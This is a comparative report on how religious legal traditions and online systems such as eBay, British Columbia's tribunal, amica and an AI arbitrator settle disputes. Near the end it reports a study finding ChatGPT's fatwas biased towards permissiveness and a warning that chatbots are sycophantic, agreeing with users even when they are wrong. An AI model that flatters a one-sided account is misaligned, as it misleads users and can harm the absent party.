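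The four Sunni schools of law also disagree about whether a defendant who denies a claim can settle it. The Hanafi, Maliki and Hanbali schools allow this, since a defendant may reasonably pay to be rid of a lawsuit. Shafi'i jurists require the defendant to acknowledge the claim first. Otherwise, they argue, the claimant is selling something that may not be his. They would reject many American settlements, in which the defendant pays without admitting anything.

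After a killing, the Quran lets the victim's family demand retaliation, accept compensation or forgive. The family can bargain because the choice is its own, but no one can bargain over the fixed penalties that jurists class as God's right, such as the one for adultery.

The parties to *tahkim*, or Islamic arbitration, may attach conditions, such as a time limit or a duty to consult a particular scholar, according to New Age Islam, a website on Islamic thought. All the leading schools accept *tahkim*, but it ranks below a court judgment because the arbitrator's authority is private. Al-Ramahi nevertheless finds that Islamic jurisprudence favours arbitration over adjudication, which is compatible with this ranking because a court can have more authority and still be a worse place to settle a dispute. The schools developed their own rules on arbitration, and Bhatti (2019) traces the history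 of those rules. For example, Hanafi jurists let either side withdraw until the arbitrator rules, while many Maliki jurists don't allow withdrawal once the hearing has begun.

Verse 4:35 of the Quran prescribes two arbiters for a failing marriage, one from the husband's family and one from the wife's. Their first task is to reconcile the couple. If they fail, Maliki jurists let them dissolve the marriage even if the husband objects, while Hanafi jurists regard them as the couple's agents, who need the husband's authority to do so. Both schools cite a story about Ali, the fourth caliph. A wife told him that she would accept whatever the two arbiters decided, but her husband refused to accept a separation. Ali said the man could not leave until he had agreed to the same terms. The Malikis take this as proof that the arbiters had the power to separate the couple. The Hanafis argue that if they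 had that power, Ali would not have needed the husband to agree.

### The rabbinical court

A *beth din* is a rabbinical court, usually of three judges. A guide from the Beth Din of America (2015), an Orthodox court in New York, describes its hearings as the Jewish substitute for going to court, and they end in a binding decision. Jewish law forbids a claimant to sue in a secular court without a rabbinical court's permission. *The Prohibition Against Going to Secular Courts* (Feit, 2019) notes that the *Shulchan Aruch*, the main code of Jewish law, applies this ban even when both litigants prefer the secular court and even when that court would follow Jewish law.

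Litigants under Jewish law can have a say in who judges them. On a *zabla* panel, each side picks one judge, and those two pick the third. *ZABLA Panels and Courts* (Reiss, 2023) says this worked well in Talmudic times because each litigant was comfortable with at least one of the judges.

The court can decide a case by *din*, the strict law, or by *pshara*, compromise. *Pesharah vs. Din* (Rosensweig, 2020) defines pshara as a settlement that the court imposes, usually with the litigants' prior permission. That is arbitration under the definitions used here, although the judges may also propose terms that the litigants can refuse.

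The rabbis of the Talmud disagreed about whether a judge should compromise. In *Sanhedrin 6*, Rabbi Eliezer, son of Rabbi Jose the Galilean, calls compromise a sin. He argues that judgment belongs to God, so the law must "cut through the mountain". Later commentators explained that a judge who gives a litigant less than the law allows is stealing from him. Rabbi Joshua ben Korha calls compromise a good deed. He cites the prophet Zechariah's call for a judgment of truth and peace, and reasons that strict justice brings no peace, so the prophet must have meant compromise. Rabbi Simeon ben Manasya allows a judge to suggest a settlement only until he knows which way the verdict will go.

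Shapira argues in *The Debate Over Compromise and the Goals of the Judicial Process* that the dispute was narrower than later readers thought. The earliest sources use one word for compromise in general and another, *bitsu'a*, for a ruling in which the judge divides the disputed property himself. Only bitsu'a was controversial, and no rabbi objected to two people settling their own quarrel, as they do in mediation. Shapira explains Simeon's time limit by arguing that people who settle do not know who would win, so a judge who compromises for them should not know either. If he already knows that one side is right, he is asking that side to give up something it would have kept.

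Joshua's view prevailed, and the codes praise a court that often compromises. Rosensweig gives three reasons. Both sides may leave satisfied and therefore keep to the result. Judges may also award money for wrongs that the strict law leaves uncompensated. If Dunn had spread lies about Marsh, for example, strict Jewish law would give Marsh nothing for the defamation, but under pshara the judges could order Dunn to pay. Finally, judges can rely on strong circumstantial evidence where the strict law may demand two witnesses.

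Rabbinical judges who settle a case by compromise (*pesharah*) need not split every claim down the middle. Sefaria's *Gray Matter II, Beit Din, Pesharah in Theory and in Practice* cites the Talmud's scorn for "midway judges" who routinely do so, and quotes a present-day judge who says "100% to 0%" can be a proper compromise. The Beth Din of America usually uses compromise close to the law, which still follows Jewish law's view of who did wrong. Some authorities say that the award may differ by no more than a third from what the strict law would give. In pure compromise, the judges instead try to work out what terms each litigant would accept.

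Authorities also disagree about how hard judges should push for compromise. Most think judges should actively persuade litigants, but some think offering the choice is enough. Rabbinical judges in Tunisia used to suggest terms to each litigant alone, so that neither would refuse out of pride in front of the other. An American mediator might meet Marsh and Dunn separately for the same reason. Rabbi Shlomo Levy warns that courts now impose compromise too freely when the strict law would require an oath, and that this may be driving thousands of Jews to the civil courts.

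Some matters should not be traded in a settlement. To end a Jewish marriage, the husband must give his wife a *get*, a bill of divorce, and she must accept it. Without it, neither can remarry, and the wife's children by another man may carry a stigma of illegitimacy that passes to later generations (Beth Din of America, *Explaining Jewish Divorce*, 2024). In a secular mediation, a husband who cares little about the get could offer it in exchange for the house. He would be selling his wife the freedom to remarry, even though the exchange would look like an ideal trade because he loses nothing by giving the get and it means a great deal to her.

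*The Proper Timing of a Get* (Zylberman) recommends giving the get, the Jewish bill of divorce, as soon as the couple have separated with no realistic hope of reconciliation, even if property and custody are still in dispute. One rabbinical court, described in the journal of the Jewish Orthodox Feminist Alliance (JOFA, 2025), ends all bargaining over the get once it rules that the couple must divorce. A mediator who tried to help the wife by adding a financial penalty for delay could make things worse, because the husband must act of his own free will. The Beth Din of America warns that illicit duress, which can be financial, makes the get invalid.

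According to the Mishnah, the oldest layer of the Talmud, paying compensation for an injury does not bring forgiveness. The person who caused the injury must also ask the victim's pardon, and the victim should not be so cruel as to refuse it.

### Christian conciliation

In chapter 18 of Matthew's gospel, Jesus describes what to do when a fellow believer has done wrong. The injured person first raises the matter in private. If that fails, they return with one or two witnesses, and if that also fails, they take the matter to the church. Someone who ignores even the church is then treated as an outsider. Paul tells the Christians of Corinth that believers should not sue each other before unbelievers and would do better to accept being wronged.

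In the United States, mostly evangelical organisations have turned these texts into a procedure. At Ambassadors of Reconciliation, which runs the Institute for Christian Conciliation, the process begins with coaching, in which one or both parties learn to approach the dispute privately on biblical principles. If that fails, they go to mediation, and if mediation fails, they can go to arbitration. The organisation calls the process conciliatory rather than adversarial, but training materials from the Christian Legal Society (2023) describe arbitration as a formal, adversarial process that ends in an award the courts will enforce. The arbitrator's power comes partly from a contract. According to Ambassadors of Reconciliation's *ICC Contract Clauses*, American courts will usually hold a reluctant party to a clause that requires this kind of arbitration.

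The mediation covers both "personal offenses" and "material issues". In the secular mediation, Dunn's apology for sawing the branches was part of a package that included half the cost of the paving. A Christian conciliator would treat the apology as a confession that Dunn had a duty to make, no matter how much Marsh paid. Marsh would also have a duty to forgive. Later in the same chapter of Matthew, Peter asks whether forgiving someone seven times is enough, and Jesus gives a far larger number. Marsh therefore could not withhold forgiveness to get a better price for the paving, but could still ask Dunn to pay for the damage, since forgiving a person does not cancel the debt.

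The duty to reconcile can do harm when one person is afraid of the other. A wife whose husband beats her cannot safely begin with a private talk, and a church that presses her to forgive may send her back to him. If she refuses to reconcile, she may feel that she is disobeying God as well as her neighbours.

Churches differ over the final step and over what believers may settle. Some Amish communities shun a member who will not repent, while many Protestant churches would only end the person's membership. The Catholic Church has its own courts and a code of canon law. The code urges believers to avoid lawsuits but does not let them privately settle matters of the public good or anything else they are not free to decide for themselves. For example, a Catholic couple can settle who gets the house but not whether their marriage was valid.

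Believers do not always use religious systems for settling disputes. Bill Bontrager, a former Minnesota judge, travelled the country promoting conciliation. In *Christians in Conflict*, a 1991 Christianity Today article, he complained about the attitude of one Christian leader after another and wondered why anyone on the street should listen.

### One estate under two religious laws

In a hypothetical case, a widower dies and leaves two sons and a daughter. He owned a shop, a flat and savings, each worth $200,000, and his will divides everything equally. The elder son has run the shop for years, the younger needs cash, and the daughter lives in the flat. An interest-based mediator would find this easy to settle, because each child can take what he or she values most, the shares are equal, and all three can accept the will as an objective standard.

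The religious shares are quite different.

| | Elder son | Younger son | Daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediated agreement | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Jewish law | $400,000 | $200,000 | An allowance and a dowry |
| Islamic law | $240,000 | $240,000 | $120,000 |

*The Halakhic Will* (Reiss, 2023) explains that under Jewish law, the sons inherit and the firstborn takes a double portion. A will that divides the estate differently has no force under that law. People can usually agree to depart from the Torah's rules on money, but the medieval codifier Maimonides classed inheritance with ritual law, which they cannot change by agreement. Rabbi Moshe Feinstein suggested that a will valid under the law of the land might be enforceable, but other authorities have generally not accepted this.

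The children can still reach the mediator's result, because the sons may give away what they have inherited. The flat would then be a gift from the elder son alone, who would give up half of his $400,000 while his brother gave up nothing. If a mediator told him that the will already entitled his sister to the flat, his consent would rest on a mistake. The timing also matters. If the elder son had agreed, while his father was alive, to give up his double portion in return for a promise of the shop, the waiver would normally have been void.

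Their father could have avoided the problem with what Reiss calls a halakhic will, after *halakha*, Jewish law. He takes on a debt to his daughter larger than everything he owns, say $1 million, payable from one minute before his death. The document cancels the debt if her brothers give her an equal share. If they refuse, the whole estate goes to her to pay the debt. Because it is improper under the Talmud to bypass the lawful heirs completely, he also sets aside something for them alone, such as his religious books or at least $1,000.

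If the family is Muslim, the Quran gives each son twice a daughter's share. Sunni law also bars a bequest to an heir unless the other heirs consent, and most Sunni jurists do not treat consent given before the death as binding. After the father dies, each brother can give his sister $40,000, which brings her to $200,000 and lets her keep the flat. Twelver Shia law allows a bequest to an heir of up to a third of the estate without anyone's consent. The father could therefore have left his daughter $100,000 and let the other $500,000 follow the Quranic shares, which would have given each of the three children $200,000.

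A Muslim mediator also has to protect the daughter from a bad bargain. Suppose her brothers offer her $50,000 to sign away her claim, and she agrees to keep the peace. A mediator who never gives an opinion on the outcome might record that as a settlement. She is allowed to give up property freely, but she should first know that $120,000 is hers and that her brothers' offer of less than half is not a favour.

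### Could a machine hold the office?

Religious authorities have said much more about AI as a source of rulings than about AI as a mediator. In Islam, the debate has mostly been about the *fatwa*, a scholar's opinion on a point of religious law. *The Critique of Alternative Dispute Resolution under Islamic Law* (Shittu-Adenuga, Abiola and Mustapha, 2023) lists the fatwa as one way to settle a dispute out of court, so the debate is also relevant to dispute settlement.

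Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's fatwa authority, ruled in January 2026 that Muslims may not rely entirely on tools such as ChatGPT to interpret the Quran, because the results may be conjecture or wrong, according to Aaj News' *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026). The fatwa in About Islam's *Can AI Be Used for Islamic Fatwas and Fiqh?* (2025) allows AI as a tool for finding and checking information but denies that it can replace a reliable authority, because Islamic knowledge passes from one trustworthy scholar to the next. Greater accuracy would weaken the first objection but not the second, since even a program that was always right would not belong to that chain of scholars.

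Accuracy still matters for settlement. *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2026) compared fatwas from ChatGPT with those of human scholars and found that ChatGPT's were systematically biased towards permissiveness, because it relied on secondary sources over authoritative collections. An AI mediator with that bias would tend to approve trades that the law forbids, such as the one involving the shopkeeper's $11,000.

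Jewish authorities are divided. *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019) is a ruling on Sabbath labour, ritual and life-and-death decisions. The law committee of the Conservative movement, a denomination less strict than Orthodoxy, approved it by 18 votes to none. The ruling allows machines to assist but holds that they are not moral agents, since they cannot grasp the significance of an act or accept responsibility for it. The Vatican similarly said in 2025 that only a human being is truly a moral agent.

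In *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings*, the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham argues that much of the resistance to AI rulings comes from a phobia of technology. He sees no objection in principle to relying on software that is expert enough, but he makes an exception for bodies with formal authority, such as the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel.

The Talmud contains support both for and against accepting an AI system as a judge. *Sanhedrin 6* warns judges to remember that God will call them to account, and a judge whom the litigants accepted on condition that he follow the Torah must pay for his mistake himself. A company could pay for its AI system's errors, but the system itself would have nothing to lose and no divine judgment to fear. On the other hand, the Mishnah lets litigants accept judges who would normally be disqualified, even three cowherds, and two litigants might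 argue that their consent could also qualify a machine. But cowherds are people who can answer for their decisions, so most authorities would probably reject the comparison.

Even then, the litigants could treat the machine's figure as a proposal and sign an agreement to it. If its terms were lawful, the agreement would bind them as a contract under both Jewish and Islamic law. A machine would be best suited to pure compromise, where the task is to estimate what each side would accept. Compromise close to the law is harder because the judges must also decide who behaved badly.

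In Christian conciliation, a chatbot could most easily help with the coaching, which doesn't require holding any office. It could help Dunn prepare an honest apology before going next door. But Dunn would still have to apologize to Marsh, and if the visit failed, the next step in Matthew would require one or two people who could later tell the church what they had heard.

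## How have online systems settled commercial disputes?

Online dispute resolution (ODR) means negotiating, mediating or deciding disputes through an online system, with or without AI. It dates from the late 1990s and developed around internet purchases, where the buyer and seller are usually strangers and nobody expects the seller to apologise in person. Some systems apply fixed rules, others connect people with a human mediator or judge, and a few use AI to propose or draft an outcome.

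The simplest fixed-rule method is automated negotiation, a term used in *(A)I rest my case* (Duncan, Leroni and Mahomed, 2026). Each side enters a confidential limit, and a program checks whether the two ranges overlap. Suppose a builder would accept $8,000 and a customer would pay up to $10,000. The program can announce a deal at, say, $9,000 without showing either side the other's figure. If the ranges don't overlap, the figures stay confidential. The method works only once the dispute is about a sum of money.

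### eBay, PayPal and Taobao

In a hypothetical case, Rao pays $180 for a green shawl to wear at a sister's wedding, and the seller, Keller, sends a red one. Rao wants a refund and also wants Keller to apologise to the sister, who had asked the whole family to wear green.

On eBay, Rao reports that the item is not as described. Keller then has a few days to respond, for example by accepting a return or offering a partial refund. If they can't agree, Rao can ask eBay to decide under its own policy. On PayPal, the buyer similarly opens a dispute, exchanges messages with the seller, and can turn the dispute into a claim for PayPal to decide. Both companies can enforce their decisions because they can return the buyer's money and restrict the seller's account.

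At its peak, eBay's system handled about 60 million disputes a year, which Duncan and colleagues say is more than the civil courts of the United States. The comparison slightly overstates the system's achievement, since it counts a late parcel and a lawsuit over a collapsed building as one dispute each. But no court could have heard 60 million complaints about parcels, and most of those buyers would otherwise have had no remedy.

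Rao can ask for the apology in a message, and Keller may send one, but eBay can't award it. The case ends once Rao has the $180. The sister has no part in the case because she didn't buy anything.

In 2012, Taobao, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba, began letting buyers and sellers submit some disputes to a jury of other users. In the early version, up to 31 volunteers read both sides' evidence online, and the first side to get 16 votes won. The jurors knew what buyers and sellers on Taobao expected of each other, much as elders know the customs of a village. Unlike elders, they had no ties to either side and did not try to reconcile them. They could only vote for one side, not suggest another way to resolve the dispute.

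### The platform that traders ignored

The European Union's consumer platform depended on traders' cooperation. A buyer could use it to ask a trader to take their dispute to an approved dispute resolution body, but the trader could decline or not answer. Online traders had to link to the platform from their websites, which helped bring it two to three million visitors a year. According to *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), which abolished the platform, only a minority of visitors complained, and traders agreed to use a dispute resolution body for only 2% of the complaints. About 200 cases a year reached such a body, which implies roughly 10,000 complaints a year.

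The platform stopped taking complaints on 20 March 2025 and closed on 20 July. The approved bodies still exist, and consumers can approach them directly. The EU concluded that the platform was not worth its cost, which is hard to dispute at 200 cases a year. But the figures are little evidence of whether consumers like to settle disputes online, because most of those who tried never got an answer. Galilean notables can also be refused, but they keep coming back. The platform had neither that social pressure nor eBay's control over the money.

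### British Columbia's online tribunal

The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, which is backed by law, opened in 2016 and now handles small claims of up to C$5,000, condominium disputes of any size and several other kinds of case. A claimant starts with the Solution Explorer, a free program that asks questions, gives legal information and finds the right form. The parties then negotiate on a confidential platform. If they can't agree, a human case manager tries to help them reach an agreement, by phone or email, together or separately. If that also fails, a tribunal member decides the case, usually from written evidence. In most kinds of case, the tribunal refunds the fees if the parties agree early, which gives them a small incentive to settle.

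The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists 8,806 new claims and 6,928 closed claims in the year to March 2025. Of the closed claims, 54% ended by consent or withdrawal, 23% ended with a final decision, and 16% ended because a party, usually the respondent, failed to answer or broke the rules.

The 54% includes both people who settled and people who gave up, so it is not a settlement rate. In one month of 2026, the Civil Resolution Tribunal closed 548 small claims, of which the parties resolved 22 by agreement and withdrew 232. The annual report points out that many people withdraw a claim because they have reached an agreement, so the settlement rate for that month was somewhere between 4% and 46%. The same problem affects the figures for the Solution Explorer, which people used 35,146 times in the year to March 2025. Only a quarter of those uses led to a claim,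 which the tribunal takes as a sign that many people solved their problems themselves. Some probably did, but the program is anonymous, so nobody knows how many dropped the matter.

The tribunal has also become slower. HiiL's *Case study on British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2022), by a Dutch organisation that studies access to justice, gave a median of 57 days to resolve a small claim. By 2024/25 the median was 198 days. New disputes had risen by 66% in three years, and the budget had not kept up. A strike then cut case closures in October 2025 by about 55%, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *CRT Key Statistics October 2025* (2025). Open small claims rose from 4,589 in March 2025 to 6,735 in the 2026 monthly figures. Although online forms save the parties a trip to court, a person still has to mediate or decide each contested case.

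The tribunal says that satisfaction remains high except on speed. This is weak evidence, because only 487 of the roughly 11,000 people invited answered its survey.

#### Apologies, elders and Indigenous law

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Yin v. The Owners, Strata Plan BCS2478* (2026), a flat owner, Hang Yin, challenged two charges from the body that runs her building. One was for an elevator that had stopped with her tenant inside, supposedly because he had been jumping and dancing. Maintenance logs showed that the elevator had trapped people on twelve dates in nine months. Yin got back C$414.75 for the elevator, and the tribunal cancelled a charge of C$603.75 for damaged paint. The tribunal member refused her request for a written apology because "involuntary apologies serve little or no useful purpose". The tribunal gave much the same reason in *United Pallets & Crates Inc v. R &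 L Truck Repairs Ltd* (2020) for refusing a company a written apology from its usual repair shop, although the company had also failed to prove its case.

This reasoning is sound if an apology matters because it is sincere. In a sulha, though, a public show of remorse counts whether or not it is sincere. Yin might have valued even a grudging letter that her neighbours could read. She could have negotiated for it at an earlier stage, as Marsh and Dunn did, but the building's managers knew the tribunal would never make them write it.

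According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Indigenous Participants* page, a family member or Elder may attend as a helper, who can support the participant but not speak for them. A participant who wants someone else to speak and make agreements for them needs a representative. If a participant pays an Elder to help, the tribunal may order the losing side to reimburse the cost. In Navajo peacemaking, by contrast, relatives may speak about how the trouble has affected them, and the peacemaker belongs to neither side.

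In its 2021 plan, quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Reconcili(action)* blog series, the tribunal promised to go further and integrate Indigenous legal principles, protocols and practices into its processes. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2026 Reconciliation Plan* (2026) is more cautious. Its three goals are to make the tribunal better known and easier to use, to make Indigenous participants feel safe, and to recruit more Indigenous staff and members. The tribunal applies provincial legislation and the common law, and applies Indigenous law only where legislation or the courts provide for it. People who identify as Indigenous have a better chance of an oral hearing, which may matter a good deal to those from an oral tradition, but the tribunal member will normally decide their case under the same law.

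The tribunal changes its procedure for one type of dispute, claims about intimate images shared without consent. These claims skip negotiation, evidently because the designers saw that a person threatened with exposure should not have to bargain with whoever made the threat. A case manager also helps the applicant prepare the evidence. These cases took 58 days on average in 2024/25, compared with 277 for all cases.

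### Court mediation in China and India

China's courts send many civil disputes to mediation before accepting them as lawsuits. On the Supreme People's Court's online platform, the mediator may be a people's mediator, a lawyer or someone from a trade association, and can meet the parties by video. As with people's mediation, a court can confirm and enforce the parties' agreement. In principle, Rao and Keller could include an apology to the sister in their agreement, or invite her to the call. But the courts want fewer lawsuits, which gives a mediator a reason to press Rao to accept whatever Keller offers.

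In an Indian *Lok Adalat*, or "people's court", a panel often led by a serving or retired judge tries to bring the parties to a compromise. If they agree, the result has the force of a court judgment and neither side can appeal. Otherwise, the case goes back to court. Legal services authorities began holding these sessions online in 2020, during the pandemic. The panel can record almost any lawful compromise, so the parties have more freedom over the terms than they do on eBay.

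Consent is especially important because there is no appeal, but people who consent in a short video call may not be well informed. Lenders trying to recover unpaid loans provide much of the work for India's private ODR platforms, such as Sama and Presolv360. A bank that takes part in thousands of cases learns which terms borrowers will accept, while most borrowers take part only once. India's securities regulator has also required brokers to use an ODR system since 2023. A human conciliator first tries to settle an investor's complaint, and an arbitrator can decide it if that fails.

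### An arbitrator that drafts its own awards

On 3 November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers arbitrations, launched an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes between two parties willing to argue from documents alone. Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 of the association's past construction awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025).

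Both parties must agree to use the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator. According to the association's page on the system, the parties first submit their claims, evidence and legal arguments. The system summarises these, and each party can correct the summary. It then analyses the main issues for a human arbitrator, who can revise the analysis. Next, the system drafts an award, which the human arbitrator edits and issues. The award is binding. The system's name is misleading because legally the arbitrator is a person.

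The parties never see the system's analysis of the issues or its draft award. Human arbitrators don't usually circulate their drafts either, but here the parties cannot tell whether the arbitrator reconsidered the case or merely approved the system's draft. The difference can affect whether an award stands. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI, and considers how anyone could detect such reliance in an award with no obvious errors.

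The association reports that "early results" show cases finishing 20–25% faster and costing at least 35% less. But *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the large American law firm Quinn Emanuel, notes that the system had not issued its first award as of March 2026, when the association was already advertising such savings. These figures are better read as estimates until the association publishes results from a good number of finished cases. Quinn Emanuel expected the service to expand to other types of case later in 2026. The association has also built a simulator that predicts an outcome from one side's submission, which could help a company decide whether to settle before it files a claim.

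AI already has a larger role in some less formal settings. Duncan and colleagues report that insurers increasingly use it to assess and resolve simple claims without a human adjuster. The researchers consider using AI for translation and summaries uncontroversial, but they want much closer scrutiny when people use it to predict outcomes, judge credibility or make decisions.

### Is commerce neutral ground?

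| System | How it works | Who decides if the parties cannot agree | Can a party get an apology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay and PayPal | Fixed stages, then a company decision | The company, under its own policy | Only if the seller offers one |
| Taobao jury | A vote by other users | The jurors, by site rules and their own sense of fairness | Only if the other side offers one |
| EU platform (closed) | Referral to an approved body | Nobody, unless the trader accepted the referral | It depended on the body |
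| Civil Resolution Tribunal | Online negotiation, then a human case manager | A tribunal member, under provincial law | By agreement but not by order |
| Chinese court mediation | Human mediators online | A judge, if the case becomes a lawsuit | By agreement |
| Online Lok Adalat | A human panel online | Nobody; the case returns to court | By agreement |
| AI arbitrator | AI analyses and drafts, and a human revises | The human arbitrator, under the contract and the law | Only if the parties settle separately |

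One view is that differences between traditions matter little in commerce. Buyer and seller are strangers who chose to deal on published terms. They have no relationship to repair, and a refund is useful in any culture. If eBay had to convene Rao's family and Keller's over a $180 shawl, the process would cost more than the shawl and nobody would use it. The popularity of these systems gives this view some support, although a buyer with a complaint about an eBay seller has few other places to take it.

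The opposing view is that the platforms export one model of the consumer complaint, in which a dispute has one buyer and one seller, concerns an item or a payment, and ends once the money is transferred. Sellers in any country must accept this model to reach eBay's customers. The company that writes the rules also earns its income from the people who trade under them. Arnone and Giacalone (2026), in *Designing Inclusive Crypto-Asset Dispute Resolution*, warn that dispute services run by exchanges and online platforms can lack independence, transparency and accountability. They propose that AI help users understand their rights and organise their evidence, while people keep making the decisions that need judgement.

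The tribunal's cases show that the parties to commercial disputes sometimes know each other or want more than money. The company in the truck case had a regular repair shop, and it asked for an apology as well as C$4,181.33. Yin had to go on dealing with the people who ran her building. Two cases are too few to show how often people want more than money, and the platforms' case counts can't show it either, because a form with no place to ask for an apology leaves no record of who wanted one.

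Even a money award can conflict with a party's religious beliefs. The tribunal added C$48.72 in interest to Yin's award, as provincial law requires. A Muslim claimant who regarded that interest as *riba* could decline to collect it, but a Muslim who lost would have to pay it. Both might have preferred to settle without interest, which the negotiation stage allows. The question would hardly arise on a platform that only offers refunds.

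The neutral view is therefore strongest for cheap, one-off purchases, where speed matters most and few people want more than their money back. It is much weaker for disputes with suppliers, landlords and local tradespeople, because customers may have to keep dealing with them. Taobao's juries also show that marketplaces can decide cases in quite different ways, so commerce does not require eBay's procedure.

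When a system uses fixed rules, critics can read them and object. An AI system trained on past awards also learns the habits of the arbitrators who wrote them, which nobody has written down. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) lists "cultural nuances" and cross-border cases among the features expected in later phases. But from its first case, the system will apply the views in the 1,500 awards it was trained on about what a contractor owes a client and what excuses a delay.

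## How is AI used in family and communal conflict?

For families, online systems mostly help couples divide their property and plan the care of their children. In communal conflict, mediators have mainly used AI to find out what large numbers of people think. Unlike a buyer and a seller, who can part after a refund, separated parents may have to deal with each other for another fifteen years, and neighbouring communities for generations.

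### The Dutch divorce platform

Rechtwijzer, roughly "signpost to justice", began in 2007 as a Dutch website that guided people through legal problems. The Dutch Legal Aid Board later added a service for separating couples, developed with HiiL and Modria, an American company that grew out of eBay and PayPal. HiiL's *Case study One Stop Shop Uitelkaar* (2022) gives the Board's aims as reducing the cost of conflict, letting couples own the solution, and saving the system money.

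The service relied on guided questions and human professionals, and no AI proposed terms. One partner completed an intake, and the site then invited the other to do the same. It asked the second partner for their own ideas so that they did not start by reacting to the first partner's demands. The couple then worked through arrangements for the children, housing, money and debts, maintenance, and future communication. HiiL's *Rechtwijzer* describes the method as interest-based, but the site also explained the legal rules on matters such as child support, so that nobody gave up a right without knowing it. A couple who got stuck could pay a fixed fee to bring in a mediator or ask for a decision. A neutral lawyer reviewed the final agreement.

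Nearly 60% of those who started a case got their partner to join, reached an agreement and registered the separation. Couples spent an average of 24.3 hours on the process, spread out as they liked. More than 70% of participants found the process fair to a great or very great extent, and 84% felt more in control of their separation. These are good results, but HiiL helped build the platform and its users had chosen it, so the ratings cannot show that the platform was better than an ordinary divorce.

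The partners announced in March 2017 that their cooperation had ended, and people still disagree about why. Legal Futures' *Pioneering ODR platform to rein in ambitions after commercial setback* points to commercial reasons and a failed attempt to expand abroad. According to Smith's *Make haste slowly* (2017), Sir Terence Etherton, then the head of civil justice in England and Wales, thought people preferred the courts. He was defending his own plan for an online court at the time.

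HiiL rejects that explanation. Without much marketing, the platform handled 2–3% of Dutch separations, and up to 5% after press coverage. HiiL puts more of the blame on institutions. Legal aid boards spent 80–95% of their budgets on lawyers and had no settled way to pay for anything else, while the Dutch bar lobbied for lawyers to do the intake. HiiL also admits that it could have raised marketing money itself. Some of its designers thought the real obstacle was getting the second partner to take part. The EU's consumer platform also struggled to get traders to take part. British Columbia's tribunal avoids this problem because it can decide a case against someone who never answers.

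Judging by HiiL's figures, it is unlikely that the Dutch disliked the service. But it handled only 2–3% of separations in a small country, which was evidently too few to support it. Reaching a larger share would have required either more public money or some pressure on reluctant partners. A scaled-down successor, Justice42, took over with a site called uitelkaar.nl and added face-to-face contact with lawyers. By 2021, according to the Dutch Legal Aid Board's *Legal aid in the Netherlands* (2021), low-income clients could get legal aid to use it.

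### How amica suggests a split

National Legal Aid, which represents Australia's legal aid commissions, launched amica in June 2020 with federal funding. Unlike the Dutch platform, amica suggests how much each partner should get. Both partners list their assets, debts and contributions, including years spent looking after children, and upload supporting documents. The site turns their answers into proposed statements, which they discuss until they agree.

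An AI system then suggests a percentage split. Canny (2021), who ran the project, explains in *Can AI help resolve family law disputes?* that the system considers the couple's assets and circumstances, the agreements that similar couples commonly reach, and how courts generally handle such cases. In an example on amica's *Fairly divide up your money and property* page, the user would receive $450,000 and a former partner called Sam $550,000. The user can accept this split and send it to Sam, or propose a different one and give reasons. Once they agree on the percentages, they decide who keeps the house, the car and everything else.

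If the couple agree on a split that differs from the suggestion by 20% or more, amica will not finalise it. Suppose Sam wants the user to have 70% because the children will stay in the family home. Even if both think this is fair, they will have to write up their agreement elsewhere. The limit protects someone whose partner is pressing for a very bad deal, but it also applies when a partner is being unusually generous.

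Amica works like an evaluative mediator, and it leaves the couple to raise their own reasons for wanting something other than what it suggests. That may suit people who mainly want to know what is normal. But a suggested figure also pulls later offers towards it. If the developers ever trained the system on agreements shaped by its own suggestions, its picture of "what similar couples do" would partly reflect those suggestions.

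The part of amica that deals with children uses no AI. Parents choose their days and nights on a shared calendar, and the site turns these into a parenting agreement. Only the couple can take part, and amica's *Common questions* page refers grandparents to a legal helpline.

In amica's first six months, couples began almost 2,000 matters and finalised more than 220 property agreements. Many of the other cases were probably still open, so a success rate can't be calculated from these numbers. By August 2026 amica had helped more than 17,000 couples, according to CBA National's *The case for court-hosted AI family mediation in Canada* (2026). That is substantial use for a voluntary service, but the figures don't show how many agreements were fair or lasted.

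### Filtering hostile messages

Vertin (2024) describes OurFamilyWizard, an app for separated parents, as notable for using AI to prevent disputes. Its ToneMeter marks hostile wording before a parent sends a message, much as a spelling checker marks typing errors. A parent who has written "You never think of anyone but yourself, where is Mia's coat?" can then cut the message down to the question about the coat or send it unchanged.

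The filter in amica is stricter. Canny says it blocks inappropriate comments from reaching the former partner and notifies the sender that such language is not allowed.

Both tools can help parents avoid pointless fights, but they assess messages by their wording, which is a poor guide to danger. "I'll be outside your office at six" is polite, but it is frightening to someone who has moved away to escape the sender. An abusive parent can also learn to write messages that pass the filter. If a tool blocks a threat, the recipient gets no warning and may have no evidence to show a court. Marking the message and letting the sender decide whether to send it preserves that evidence, but it also lets insults through.

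### One spouse and a chatbot

These tools are designed for two people, but a general chatbot usually gets only one person's account. American divorce lawyers told Washingtonian (2025) that clients list their money and properties and ask ChatGPT what a good settlement would be. One said that clients occasionally come back with useful ideas, but that ChatGPT cannot answer as a lawyer who understands the family would.

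Deccan Chronicle's *Vadodara Couple's Marital Dispute Takes AI Turn, Divorce Suggested* (November 2026) reported that a teacher in India had allegedly recorded arguments at home and sought a divorce after following AI suggestions, and that a women's helpline intervened. The marriage may have been failing anyway, so the case illustrates the worry about AI marital advice more than it justifies it.

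Natalie Byrom, a former technology adviser to the courts service in England and Wales, warns in a report that chatbots might make family conflict worse. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users even when the users are wrong. Byrom fears that this will make good-faith litigants intransigent and encourage domestic abusers, who can also use AI to flood the courts with plausible documents (Hilborne, 2026, *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"*). A human mediator who met only one spouse would also hear a one-sided story, but would normally expect to hear from the other spouse.

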